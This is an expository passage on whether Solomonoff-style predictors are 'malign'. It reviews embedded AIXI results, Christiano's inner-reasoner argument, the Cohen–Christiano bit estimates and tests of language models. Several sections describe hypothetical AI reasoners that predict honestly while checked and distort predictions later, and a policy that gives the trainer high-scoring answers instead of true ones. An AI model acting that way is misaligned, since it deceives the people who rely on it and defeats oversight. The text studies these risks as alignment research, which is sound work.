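Suppose the predictor gives weight to only two hypotheses, three quarters to "a shortage every month" and one quarter to "never a shortage". It publishes a 75% chance of a shortage, drivers panic, and the pumps run dry. It loses log2(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, drops the second hypothesis and makes no further errors. If the weights are swapped, it publishes a 25% chance, nobody panics, and it again loses 0.42 bits and then nothing. Both records easily satisfy the error bound, but the prior, which depends on the choice of machine, determined whether the town had fuel.

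In a more realistic version, shortages occur in 30% of months after a low forecast and in 99% of months after a high one. Two forecasts, 30% and 99%, are then accurate when published. The average log loss is 0.88 bits a month for the first and only 0.08 for the second, because a near-certain shortage is easier to predict. Soares asks whether a predictor should get a better score for making its environment more predictable, and under log loss it does. Solomonoff induction doesn't choose its forecasts to improve its score, since it only averages over hypotheses. But people who select predictors by their scores would favor the one that forecasts 99% and so causes more shortages.

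The error bound does not capture this, because it compares predictors on the same record. On the record that follows from publishing 30%, no computable predictor does much better than M in the long run. A different published forecast would have led to a different record, which the bound does not cover.

Convergence also fails when forecasts defeat themselves. Suppose the government releases reserve fuel whenever the published probability of a shortage is above one half, which prevents the shortage, and otherwise a shortage occurs. The government is then carrying out Putnam's construction, and the predictor loses at least one bit every month. If the predictor is M, the record is M's diagonal sequence, which is incomputable and so falls outside M's guarantee of convergence. The government's rule is easy to compute, and the sequence is incomputable only because the rule takes M's forecasts as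 input.

A predictor can also affect the world through the computation it does before it prints anything. In Soares's "Heating Up" game, an agent can take one prize from a box or crack the box open and take ten. Cracking it requires a very long computation, and a thermometer destroys all the prizes if the agent's hardware gets too hot. The reward therefore depends on how the agent arrived at its action, not only on the action. An environment that receives only the agent's actions cannot represent this.

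### What Wyeth and Hutter proved

Researchers have often claimed that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent. Wyeth (2025) reports in a post that he could find no solid formal proof of this, so he and Hutter looked for one. They studied the most direct way of including the agent in its own model of the world, a variant they call joint AIXI.

Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside, so its hypotheses predict what the environment will return for given actions but don't predict the actions themselves. Joint AIXI puts actions and observations into one sequence and applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole sequence, so each program has to predict both. To predict the result of an action, it conditions on the history with that action added. Its own actions are therefore evidence about which program is producing the sequence.

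AIXI's real actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so the true history comes from outside the class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They use a simple environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct reward falls below a fixed number less than 1 infinitely often. The product of these probabilities, which is the probability of the whole reward record, therefore tends to zero, and the total loss grows without limit. Ordinary AIXI's total loss in this environment is finite because its prior gives the environment a fixed positive weight.

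Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved the underlying theorem in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). They asked whether M can learn a pattern in some of the bits when the rest follow no computable rule. For example, in a stream of images and labels, a simple rule may determine the labels from the images even if no simple rule generates the images. They found that M can fail even when every second bit repeats the one before.

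The failure disappears if one normalises M, rescaling its probabilities for 0 and 1 so that they add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues prove that normalised M eventually predicts every bit that a computable rule determines from the bits before it, whatever the other bits are. (The rule must also be able to tell which bits it covers.) The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Let x be the record so far. One can cut off any program that prints x and then breaks the pattern at its first mistake, which turns it into a program for a single finite string.
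2. All the programs of that kind for one string have a combined weight of about 2^-K, where K is the string's complexity. Flipping the last bit of a string barely changes its complexity, so the wrong continuation of x gets at most about 2^-K(x'), where x' is x with the correct bit added.
3. M(x') also counts programs that print x' and then continue. On every infinite sequence, M(x') eventually exceeds 2^-K(x') by any factor one cares to name, so the wrong bit's share shrinks to zero.

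So when plain M fails on the copied bits, the missing probability has gone to the possibility that no more bits will come, not to the wrong bit.

Wyeth and Hutter use this result to show that a normalised joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment in its class, even if an adversary picks its actions. They doubt that the proof extends to environments that involve chance, but this remains an open question. They have also formalised how the plain version can fail to learn under hostile actions, but it is not known whether joint AIXI would ever produce the sequences that cause this failure when choosing for itself. Other researchers change the hypothesis class itself. Some use reflective oracles or infra-Bayesian physicalism, while Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) propose, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, agents that predict their own actions within a class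 containing agents like themselves. None of Wyeth and Hutter's theorems concerns an agent that destroys or rewrites itself, so the volcano case still rests on informal argument.

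## Opaque hypotheses: predicting well by way of another reasoner

A program can predict a river's level by simulating the rain, the soil and the flow of water. This program specifies the data directly, because it describes the process that produces them. Another program might simulate a hydrologist and print the hydrologist's forecasts. That is an *indirect specification*, because it describes a reasoner that predicts the data. Solomonoff induction weights both programs by their length and their fit to the data, and its updating rule does not favor the direct one.

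An *opaque hypothesis* predicts well, but people cannot read or check the reasons for its predictions. Opacity is different from complexity, error and overfitting. A river model with ten thousand measured constants is complex, but an engineer can inspect each constant. A model that leaves out melting snow is wrong, and its forecasts will fail during the spring floods. An overfitted model fits accidents of the past record, so it does badly on data held back for testing. An opaque hypothesis does well on such data, but nobody can tell by inspecting it when it would stop predicting well.

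The hypotheses that worry critics are both indirect and opaque, but a hypothesis can be one without the other. A program that calls a well-documented forecasting tool is indirect but need not be opaque, and a million interacting statistical rules would be opaque without containing a reasoner.

### A wasteful programming language

The example in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* shows why short programs might take the indirect route. It uses an imaginary language, python^10, which is like Python except that the programmer must type every letter and digit outside quotation marks ten times in a row. Python also has an instruction, exec, that runs quoted text as a program.

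Printing "Hello, world!" takes 22 characters in Python and 67 in python^10. Putting the Python version inside exec takes 66, of which 44 are the repeated letters of exec with its brackets and quotation marks. That saves only one character, but the 44 characters stay the same however long the program is. A program of 1,000 letters takes 10,000 characters when written directly in python^10 and 1,044 when put inside exec. At eight bits a character, the exec version is more than 70,000 bits shorter. A language without exec would give a similar result, because a long program could begin with an interpreter for a better language. This is the interpreter from the invariance theorem, except that here it is selected by the preference for short programs rather than by the user.

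Suppose the designers of python^10 gave it a safety rule that Python lacks, such as a ban on deleting files. The text inside exec runs under Python's rules, so the safety rule covers only the first 44 characters of the shortest program for nearly every task.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that random programs are a wasteful language in much the same sense, and that the better language inside them may be a mind. His argument runs as follows:

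1. A universal prior's guarantee holds only up to a constant factor, which can decide which hypothesis leads on a finite record.
2. Drawing a program at random is a poor way to guess what the world is like, even in a sensible programming language.
3. A reasoner can find a better prior before it sees any data. It can restrict its attention to worlds that explain why it exists and in which its choices matter, which rules out the overwhelming majority of programs. It can also consider which descriptions are natural, instead of accepting whatever an arbitrary language makes short.
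4. Some programs contain such reasoners. If specifying the reasoner takes fewer bits than its better prior saves, the indirect hypothesis has more weight than the direct one.
5. The predictor's forecasts then come mostly from the reasoner.

The fourth step is a comparison of lengths. Let d be the number of bits needed to specify the intended hypothesis directly, and r the number needed to specify the reasoner. Suppose that the reasoner's own prior gives the intended hypothesis a probability of 2^-e. The indirect route has more weight if

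r + e < d.

If d is 1,000, r is 300 and e is 670, the indirect route takes 970 bits. These invented numbers give it the same 30-bit advantage as the rival in the example of the two hypotheses.

This advantage is limited. Suppose the reasoner works from a list of hypotheses and their weights. Another program could run the reasoner, use about e bits to pick the intended hypothesis from its list, and then follow that hypothesis. It would need r + e bits, plus some number x for the code that finds and reads the list. Since this program makes the same predictions as the intended hypothesis, its weight counts towards that hypothesis, and the reasoner's advantage is at most about x bits. The advantage can therefore be large only if the reasoner's forecasts are much easier to read off than its beliefs. The number x might be small for well-organized software, but it could be very large for a mind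 whose beliefs are spread through something like a brain.

Christiano thinks indirect hypotheses will dominate for realistic data, though he says there is no sharp line between the two kinds. The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth depends on quantities that nobody has measured. The dispute over hypotheses that compute whole universes is largely about how large those quantities are.

Christiano worries that a predictor that works this way may generalise badly to questions whose answers nobody can check. AI systems with simple goals may never need those answers, so the flaw would mainly handicap systems meant to serve people. He also worries that a reasoner with almost any long-term aim has a motive to predict well while others are checking, and loses that motive when they stop. He is unsure how serious either problem is in practice, but regards both as huge obstacles in theory.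 His preferred remedy is a better prior, one that no inner reasoner could predictably improve on.

### Why a later change adds no length

A copy of the intended hypothesis with an exception added is longer than the original, because it needs an instruction that says when to depart from the truth. A program that contains a reasoner doesn't need that instruction, because the reasoner's aims and decisions follow from the rules and starting state the program specifies. In the same way, a short program for the digits of π determines the thousandth digit without containing it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes this argument in reply to the objection that malign predictors must be more complex. The simulated agents work out for themselves that they should predict well first and exert influence later, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length. Their reasoning takes computing time, which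 the Solomonoff prior doesn't penalise.

The reply removes a penalty but doesn't create an advantage, because a reasoner that only wants to be right also has no exception in its program, and it never departs from the truth. Which of the two has more weight depends on how many bits it takes to specify their aims. Christiano argues that many aims would produce the same good predictions during checking, and that some may be easier to specify than honesty.

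### Questions that nobody can check

The error bound covers only predictions that are later checked against outcomes. In a separate argument, also from 2020, Christiano examined questions whose answers are not checked this way. Suppose people train a model to predict what Alice will say, by comparing its predictions with her words. The model may come to represent her thoughts in detail but have no way to answer "What is Alice thinking?"

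He calls information accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that supplies checkable information also supplies it. Everything else is inaccessible. For example, the information on a bank statement is accessible, but the amount of money the customer really has may not be.

To learn Alice's thoughts, one could train the model further, rewarding answers that are plausible, consistent with one another and correct wherever people can check. The hope is that this produces an honest model, which translates its representation of her thoughts into words. But the translation takes extra code. A different policy treats every question as "Which answer will the trainer score most highly?" The model can already predict the trainer's scores, because they are checkable, and substituting this question may take very little code. This policy scores at least as well as the honest one, and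 better wherever the truth looks wrong to the trainer. If training favors short programs, it may favor this policy.

The translation code plays the same role as the x bits in the comparison of lengths. The information is somewhere in the model, but reading it out makes the program longer without improving a score that doesn't depend on the truth.

Christiano expects this to become dangerous if inaccessible facts give a competitive advantage and some AI systems can use them to pursue their own goals. He compares people who rely on checkable facts to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. Such a company would let its code decay and use up its customers' goodwill. People are also at a disadvantage because they would need access to one particular quantity, human flourishing, while a dangerous system needs only some accessible long-term goal.

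He calls the argument informal and lists possible ways to avoid its conclusion. One is that the score-seeking policy may need more computation than an honest one, since it first works out the truth and then decides what to say.

### How closely networks approximate the ideal

Christiano claims that the problem carries over to neural networks, because fitting a network also amounts to using a very broad prior. For this to be true, training must favor something like short programs, an inner reasoner must be short in the relevant sense, and training must be able to find it. Most of the research concerns the first condition.

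In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs. A network minimises log loss on a mixture of sources by making the mixture's own predictions, and the mixture of all random programs is the Solomonoff prior. The experiment used a computable version that limited each program to 1,000 steps and 256 symbols of output. Larger networks predicted better. All the networks had lower loss than an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss, but the bound was loose.

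Grau-Moya and colleagues could compare their networks exactly with the best possible predictor on simpler data, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on a varying number of earlier ones. The largest networks of two standard types, transformers and LSTMs, matched that predictor. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

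The match depends on conditions staying close to those in training. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, reports that the transformers failed badly on sequences four times as long as those in training. The LSTMs got worse gradually, and the exact predictor was unaffected.

The review also covers a test of Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained on text. Used as a compressor, it reduced image data to 48.0% of its original size, against 61.7% for the image format PNG, and audio to 21.0%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. This suggests that the model detects patterns far outside its training data. But billion-parameter models did worse than standard compressors on a gigabyte of data when their own size was counted, as a theory based on program length requires.

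*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) offers a proof that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior. It turns the model into a family of programs that reproduce a given text x, and shows that their combined weight is at most M(x) and rises as the model's loss falls. But that bound holds for any set of programs that output x, and the proof doesn't limit how far below M(x) the weight can be. The proof also relies on choosing a universal machine with the model's billions of parameters built in, so they don't count towards program length.

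Wan and Mei also derive a recommendation to put examples that the model finds difficult into its prompt. Using difficult examples instead of easy ones raised one small model's accuracy at detecting spam from 76.62% to 90.07%, but a larger model's only from 85.22% to 85.56%. The advice may be useful, but one doesn't need Solomonoff induction to expect difficult examples to be informative.

Ozelim and Zenil (2026) report a more demanding test in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*. They ran all 86 million valid programs of length 13 or less on a machine with five instructions, then used the results to compute exactly what a Bayesian with a simplicity prior over those programs would predict. They asked language models to infer a hidden program's behavior from examples, or to continue its output. A model scored 1 for matching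 the exact probabilities and 0 for the worst possible ones. Giving equal probability to the three possible continuations (0, 1 and "end of output") at every step scored 0.5.

The models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly, but of the 46 whose probabilities were available, 45 scored below 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 86% correctly and scored 0.33. Larger models were more accurate, but their probabilities were no closer to the standard. As the models saw more examples, they lost about one correct answer for every two they gained, while the exact predictor lost one for every nine and always recovered it.

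Much of the disagreement was about when the output would end, and the selection of tasks had distorted that part of the standard. When Ozelim and Zenil scored only the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 runs still did worse than assigning equal probabilities to both. The prompts did not describe the machine or its prior, so the test measures the models' default expectations, not their ability to reason from a stated prior. Using a different machine would also have changed the standard.

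These results are evidence against treating language models as close approximations to Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects that view in its title, though it states explicitly that the neural network in its experiment is not a stand-in for a leading language model. Christiano's argument, however, requires only a broad prior that a reasoner could improve on, and a network with a poor prior leaves more room for improvement.

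### From simplicity to what training finds

A short solution helps only if training can find it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw et al., 2026) introduces a training objective that rewards short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favored a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training methods failed to find it from a random starting point. An inner reasoner could likewise be the shortest good predictor and still never appear. The same applies to an honest solution, so the result weakens the case for expecting either one because it is simple.

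Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise arguments that infer danger from the number of bad solutions. They point out that the same reasoning would predict that networks always overfit, because far more networks fit the training data but fail on new data than succeed on both. In practice, trained networks often generalise well. Christiano weights hypotheses by length instead of counting them, so this objection does not directly refute him, but it shows that one must know how training weights the solutions.

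Appealing to simplicity does not supply that knowledge, because every computable predictor favors simplicity by some measure, as Sterkenburg notes. None of these experiments tests whether a goal-directed reasoner counts as simple by the measure that training favors.

### Similar predictions, different mechanisms

A nearly perfect match with the ideal would not rule out a dangerous exception. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* proves that a predictor can be very close to the ideal on average and still make enormous errors in rare environments. Suppose that a network's expected total loss, over sequences drawn from the training mixture, is at most 0.01 bits above the ideal's. Suppose also that the network guesses at random after one opening string with probability 2^-30 and matches the ideal everywhere else.

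Each guess adds at most 1 bit of loss, but only in about one sequence in a billion, so the allowance of 0.01 bits covers more than ten million consecutive guesses. If the network gave the correct bit a probability of only 1/1024 each time, the allowance would still cover about a million predictions. In an environment of complexity K, the excess error can be around 0.01 × 2^K, but the average over environments, weighted by the training prior, stays below 0.01. A network can therefore have a good average score and still make a serious error at one decisive step.

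The theorem covers predictions but not their causes. The same rare error could come from a random fault, a memorised exception or a scheming reasoner, and a scheming reasoner could match an honest one's record of success. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell them apart.

In simple cases they have done so. The review from Google DeepMind describes LSTMs trained on coin tosses whose internal states correspond to counts of heads and tails, which is all that an exact Bayesian needs to track. It also cites evidence that Leela Chess Zero, a chess-playing network, represents future board positions in its intermediate layers. Training can evidently produce something like planning inside a network, although nobody has fully worked out the algorithm. But looking ahead to choose a chess move is far from having a separate aim and concealing it. None of the studies described here reports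 the full mechanism, in which training for prediction selects an inner reasoner that has its own aim and changes its predictions once nobody can check them.

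## Do hypotheses containing agents outweigh the intended one?

Christiano first made the case for inner reasoners in 2016, about the ideal prior rather than trained networks. In his version, a program computes a universe from simple laws, life evolves there, and its descendants realise they may be able to influence the predictions of someone who uses a universal prior. If these simulated agents control hypotheses with enough weight to steer important predictions, the prior is *malign*. Whether they could foresee how anyone uses the prior, and whether data would expose them, are separate questions. The dispute over the weight of these hypotheses is about program lengths, and much of it is over a few dozen bits.

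### From simple laws to a message

Christiano imagines that people build a camera for an AI system in 2020, record a sequence of bits from it, and use the universal prior to predict the next bits. Money depends on the predictions. The intended hypothesis must include a bridge rule for the camera, which makes it long enough that a rival hypothesis could be shorter.

The rival starts with a large universe that has simple laws. Christiano guesses that Turing machines (a standard simple model of a computer) with only two to four internal states can compute universes rich enough for life. If life appears anywhere and spreads, goal-directed beings eventually control most of what happens. The program also needs an output channel, which is a bridge rule that can read from somewhere other than a camera. In a universe made of cells on a grid, the rule might read one particular cell at regular intervals.

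In 2021 Christiano retold the story from the agents' point of view. In his version, our descendants spread through the universe, complete physics, and find that all of it fits into a Turing machine with 22 states. They have simulated astronomical numbers of other civilizations, so they know that perhaps one in a million defines simplicity by Turing machines. They also see nothing profound in Turing machines. So the fact that their physics is so short in that particular language is a clue that they may exist only in the reasoning of someone who uses a universal prior.

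The agents spend a tiny share of their resources on this possibility. They study which civilizations use such priors, for which decisions and with what data. Then they write those data where a short program is likely to read them. For example, they might run high-energy experiments with no natural equivalent, arrange matter in star-sized clumps, or build vast numbers of cameras. When they reach a prediction they want to influence, they write data that suit their goals instead of the true data, though they never find out whether any of this worked.

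Christiano says that the details of the story are not particularly realistic. The argument requires only that some civilizations in simple universes do something similar, and the rarer these civilizations are, the more bits they add to the hypothesis. If one civilization in a thousand would try, that adds 10 bits. Michael Cohen, another AI researcher, accepted this way of counting in his 2021 reply but warned against treating 10 bits as negligible, because the gap between the two hypotheses may be small.

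### The anthropic update

The length of the agents' hypothesis has four parts:

universe + channel + motive + target.

The first is the number of bits needed to specify the laws and starting conditions of the agents' world. The second is the number needed to specify an output channel that they manage to control. The third is the number added to account for civilizations that could do this but don't. The fourth arises because the agents don't know which user they are addressing, so they (or their counterparts in similar worlds) have to spread their efforts over many possible sequences. If our sequence gets a 2^-t share of those efforts, the target adds t bits.

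Suppose the agents spread their efforts over all sequences in proportion to the prior. Our sequence would then get about the share that the intended hypothesis gives it, so specifying the target alone would take about as many bits as the whole intended hypothesis. Specifying the universe, channel and motive would take further bits, so at first it seems that hypotheses containing agents can't outweigh the intended one.

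Christiano's answer is the *anthropic update*. The agents can assume that the data come from a place where someone is using this prior for an important decision, and ignore all other sequences. A camera that a robot relies on is no simpler to locate than any other spot on Earth, he points out, only more important. If one spot in a quadrillion matters, ignoring the rest saves about 50 bits. In general, if the sequences that matter have a combined share of 2^-u of the prior, concentrating on them multiplies each one's share by 2^u. The target then costs u bits less than the intended hypothesis. Subtract the length of the intended hypothesis from both sides, and the agents have more weight if

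universe + channel + motive < u.

This assumes that the agents can identify the right sequences perfectly, which favors the hypotheses containing them. But it lets us ignore the camera's address when comparing those hypotheses with the intended one. The comparison then depends on whether a universe with willing and able agents takes fewer bits to specify than are saved by considering only the data that matter.

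The earlier limit on a reasoner's advantage depended on how easily a program could read its beliefs. That limit is loose here because the agents build their channel so that a short program can read it, but have no reason to make their beliefs equally easy to read.

### Xu's guesses

Mark Xu estimates these quantities in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Xu uses Conway's Game of Life as the universe, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers competing to write the shortest version have produced programs of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. Xu takes the 6-byte figure, since agents can concentrate on users whose machine happens to allow a short program for the agents' own world. Another 8 bytes specify an eight-by-eight starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 bytes specify the channel. The total is 16 bytes,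 or 128 bits, which Xu widens to a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

The guess about the starting pattern is the weakest of these. Xu cites a pattern of 10 cells that can grow forever in the Game of Life and a pattern of 12 cells that copies itself in a related game. Neither growth nor copying is evolution, and nobody has shown that a pattern of this size leads to anything intelligent.

Xu compares these 10 to 1,000 bytes with about a megabyte, Xu's minimum for the information in the observations of someone about to make an important decision with a particular version of the prior. That would leave almost the whole megabyte for specifying which agents care about this decision. Xu admits having some trouble with the order of reasoning, and the figure does seem to measure the wrong thing, because a program can be much shorter than the observations it outputs. By Hutter's guesses for physics and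 a location, the intended hypothesis might need only about 2,000 bytes, plus whatever is truly random in the observations. The agents can't save the random part, because they have to guess it too. If Hutter is roughly right, the anthropic update can therefore save at most thousands of bits, not millions.

Xu also estimates the update directly. Perhaps one civilization in a million, or in a billion, uses a machine on which the agents' universe has a short description, so ignoring the others saves 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, ignoring the rest saves 10 more. This total of 30 to 40 bits would not offset the description of a universe that takes 128 bits to specify.

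But Xu's factors leave out all the places where nobody is predicting anything. The choice of machine accounts for 20 to 30 bits, Christiano's unimportant spots on Earth for 50, and Hutter's figure for picking out the Sun for 75. The total is 145 to 155 bits, slightly more than the 128 bits (16 bytes) for the agents' universe, so the hypotheses containing agents outweigh the intended one. If the agents' universe takes 32 bytes instead, the intended hypothesis is ahead by about 100 bits. Christiano's 2016 guess was far more favorable to the agents. He thought their share of the prior, once it is predicting anything interesting, might exceed one in a million or one in a billion, which would put the universe, channel and motive together at no more than 20 to 30 bits.

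All of these numbers are guesses, and the number of bits attributed to the agents ranges from 20 to 8,000. Xu argues, as a fallback, that the argument needs only one suitable universe, which must be simpler than whatever else predicts the data equally well but need not be simple in absolute terms.

### Copies, addresses and the Holy One

Wei Dai, whose puzzles about uncomputable physics came up earlier, compares the two programs without estimating either. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes the comparison and calls the user's world Predictoria and the agents' world Adversaria. Dai assumes for simplicity that both have the same laws:

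- The real Predictoria: laws + Predictoria's starting conditions + a pointer to the predictor's planet.
- A copy of it: the same laws + Adversaria's starting conditions + a pointer to the copy.

Adversaria's computers and its plans to interfere develop from its starting conditions, so they add no length to its program, and the two programs should be about equally long. Dai concludes that if Adversaria makes a trillion copies, the copies together far outweigh the original. This requires civilizations like Predictoria to become like Adversaria fairly often. Dai expects the number of copies to make up for the civilizations that don't, and a trillion copies do add 40 bits of weight, while a rate of one civilization in a thousand subtracts only 10.

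Wyeth denies that running a trillion copies gives a trillion times the weight of running one. Whether Wyeth or Dai is right depends on how the program points to a copy. If it uses coordinates that take 400 bits, a trillion copies occupy a trillion addresses, so their combined weight corresponds to 360 bits, as Dai's argument requires. But if Adversaria keeps a single copy at a landmark that takes 300 bits to describe, that copy outweighs the trillion by 60 bits. If the program finds the landmark and then picks one of a trillion copies stored there, the 40 bits needed to pick one cancel the advantage of having so many.

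Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, draws the same contrast. The ordinary argument that we may live in a simulation relies on there being many simulations. Under the Solomonoff prior, one simulation is enough if it runs in a place with a very short description. Matolcsi finds this way of weighting observers bizarre. Under it, the experiences of people near a conspicuous event, such as the creation of the hottest object in the known universe, count for more because those people are easier to specify.

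Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argues that the agents gain their advantage in the pointer. She illustrates this with an allegory in her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Seven wizards summon a being of great intelligence, the Holy One, to save their world from monsters. The Holy One soon understands the world's laws and could easily repair it, but she can't stop wondering why she is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or a patch of sea. So she works out which simple universes produce civilizations, and what those civilizations want. She finds that many of them would simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view, and would store the simulation in the simplest part of their universe that they control. She concludes that she is in such a simulation, and starts serving the simulators instead of the wizards.

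Nothing about the laws of the wizards' world suggests a simulation. The simulation hypothesis explains only why the observations are hers, which matters to her because she demands an explanation of her own observations as well as of the world. A Solomonoff inductor must also account for its own observations, and the agents offer it a shorter bridge rule. Kosoy concludes that the danger extends beyond Solomonoff induction to any sufficiently powerful predictor that prefers simple explanations, treats itself as separate from the world, and can reason about what other universes contain.

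One reader replied that people don't abandon concrete commitments because of abstract arguments about the cosmos. Kosoy answered that this may only be because we know so little about the subject, and asked the reader to imagine that the simulation hypothesis explained the exact values of physical constants and nothing else did. Such evidence should persuade anyone, but the Holy One in the allegory has none, and her location alone persuades her. Christiano agrees with Kosoy that bridge rules give the agents one advantage, but he thinks they would have a second even without those rules, because they would still concentrate on the predictions that bring them influence.

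### Could the agents control the output?

Cohen's main objection is that the agents can't know which output channel to use. He describes a Turing machine that simulates a universe on some tapes and prints its predictions on another, which it never reads. What it prints has no effect on the universe, so the agents can't learn from observation what rule determines the output. In his example, the machine can print 0, print 1 or do nothing in each of 80 situations, which makes 3^80 possible rules, all equally likely as far as the agents can tell. However intelligent they are, they lose on average at least the entropy of this distribution, about 127 bits, by having to guess the rule.

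Building a beacon would then be superstition, because an object that is conspicuous to the inhabitants may have no connection to what the machine prints. Cohen says his best plan for influencing someone who was reading our universe would be to make the world go the way he wants others to believe worlds go, for example by rewarding virtue, though he thinks even this is unlikely to work.

Christiano replies that the agents only have to do better than the user's camera. The people who installed the camera knew nothing about the output rule either, and rules that happen to read it are also a minute fraction of all rules. Suppose physics were the Game of Life. The user's data would be the magnetisation of a piece of hard drive moving across the grid, and a program would need a great deal of extra code to find and decode it. Agents who understood the grid could put data where a program would need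 much less code to read it, and they could use many channels at once. If, for illustration, 2^40 of Cohen's 3^80 rules picked up a message from the agents, specifying such a rule would take 87 bits instead of 127. Christiano challenges Cohen to describe any plausible rule that reads the camera and that Christiano could not beat with a simpler rule that reads something the agents control.

Cohen also points out that for every machine that prints a 1 in a given situation, an equally simple one prints a 0, so the agents can't know which bit they are sending. Christiano answers that this ambiguity halves the weight of the camera's hypothesis too. The ambiguity also can't turn a planned 1 into a 0 only at the decisive step. If the agents have the encoding reversed, every bit of their message is inverted, and the message would already contradict the user's existing record.

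Timing raises a similar problem. The simplest channels in the Game of Life start at the first tick, long before anyone could control them. The intended hypothesis also has this problem, since its bridge rule must wait until someone builds the camera. Xu notes that a very large number can have a short description, so a late start need not make the program much longer. The agents could prepare for any late time that is easy to specify, whereas the camera's first day of operation probably takes longer to specify. Alternatively, the program could start reading after a short pattern that would hardly ever occur naturally appears at a chosen location. A cell read at every tick may change too fast for anyone to control. Xu replies that the agents would then use the simplest channel they can control.

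Cohen's bound on the bits needed for the agents' guess is correct, but it doesn't show that specifying the camera takes fewer. Christiano concedes that the camera has the advantages of existing early in history and in a world with less going on, so there are fewer candidates for a rule such as "find an interesting structure and read it". He considers both effects small, and he seems to have the better case if we count only the bits needed to specify the channel. Cohen also replies that this is the wrong comparison, because the agents must also pick out this camera's data from all the sequences they want to influence.

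### An honest program with the same advantage

If the agents' advantage comes from considering only data that matter, a program without agents could do the same. It would take the prior, keep only sequences that someone is using for an important decision, and predict from those. It would have no aims, so it would never depart from the data to serve them. This program and the agents would spread their weight over the same sequences, so the bits needed to specify the target cancel. The comparison then depends on whether the program is shorter than the combined description of the agents' universe, channel and motive.

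Christiano objects that the honest program must contain a description of the prior, written in the prior's own language, and that even simple interpreters are much longer than the simplest universes. Cohen thinks the agents face the same overhead. Any universe with advanced agents can also support general computation, so he expects universes that organise themselves into a simple computation to be at least as common as those that organise themselves into life.

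Cohen then estimated each part. The ranges are where he thought his estimate would probably (with 50% confidence) be after another hour's work.

| What the program must specify | Cohen's estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| Their world has not yet begun to print | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess a channel correctly | 40 | 18–150 |
| They choose to send the sequences that matter | 15 | 8–35 |
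| They later distort a prediction | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for agents who distort | 96 | |
| Honest program | 30 | 18–100 |

On these figures, the honest program outweighs the dishonest agents by 66 bits. Cohen later lowered the third estimate to 25 bits, which still leaves a gap of 51 bits.

Christiano would replace the first three rows with a shorter description, in which a program searches many possible worlds for a kind of beacon that agents can build and prints whatever the beacon encodes. He thinks it extremely likely that some such beacon is easier to specify than "data that someone is using for an important prediction". Cohen agreed that the search would save a lot, but he tentatively guessed that the two searches differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

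If we assume the largest difference in the agents' favor, searching for beacons takes 15 bits. The last two agent rows bring the agents' total to 35 bits, 5 more than the honest program's, so the honest program gets more weight. Christiano suggests, however, that the fourth row is mostly unnecessary, because a world with a beacon already contains agents who wanted to send a message. Without that row, the agents' total is 20 bits, 10 fewer than the honest program's, so the agents get about a thousand times more weight.

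Even then, the predictor would not be wrong by Cohen's estimate. He assigns 5 bits to distortion, which means that 31 of every 32 civilizations that send a message would keep sending accurate data, because he expects them to believe that their world's existence depends on it. So if agents controlled the entire prediction, about 97% of their weight would still be on the accurate continuation. Christiano expects most civilizations to have some agenda and to act on it eventually. Whether a prior dominated by hypotheses containing agents is also malign depends on this disagreement about the psychology of unknown beings.

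Cohen and Christiano also disagree about how willing civilizations would be to try at all. Cohen's estimates for the last two rows add up to 20 bits, or one civilization in a million. Christiano calls that surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He says a reluctant civilization could randomize and act with a probability of only 1%, which cuts the resources it expects to use by a factor of 100 and its weight by only 7 bits. Cohen objects that this cuts the benefit by the same factor, and that someone who won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes gains nothing by agreeing to buy them with a probability of 1%. Christiano replies that influence does not shrink in proportion to weight. If the agents outweigh the intended hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, they control 99.9% of the prediction, and if they act half as often, they still control 99.8%. This is true only when the agents are already far ahead and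 have few competitors, so it doesn't explain how they would get ahead. Christiano thinks the agents decisively win the comparison of lengths, and says his main doubt is whether any civilization would be motivated to do this.

### The comparison that would decide it

Wyeth used to reject the argument and changed his mind after conversations at a conference. He had assumed that the prior reasons correctly, so that if it takes simulators seriously, we should too. He now accepts that a Solomonoff inductor is inappropriately surprised to find its data coming from a predictor inside a world, and that this surprise could make it favor strange explanations. But he still doubts that the argument succeeds, because of how much it demands:

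- Adversaria must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there without help. If the program had to specify intelligence directly, it could use the same code to point at the predictor in Predictoria.
- Life must evolve fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. (Wyeth credits this point to Abram Demski.)
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, have a lot of computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals who are doing the same.
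- Predictoria must be computable, and preferably simple, or Adversaria would need far more simulations to include it. It must also be able to reason about Adversaria.

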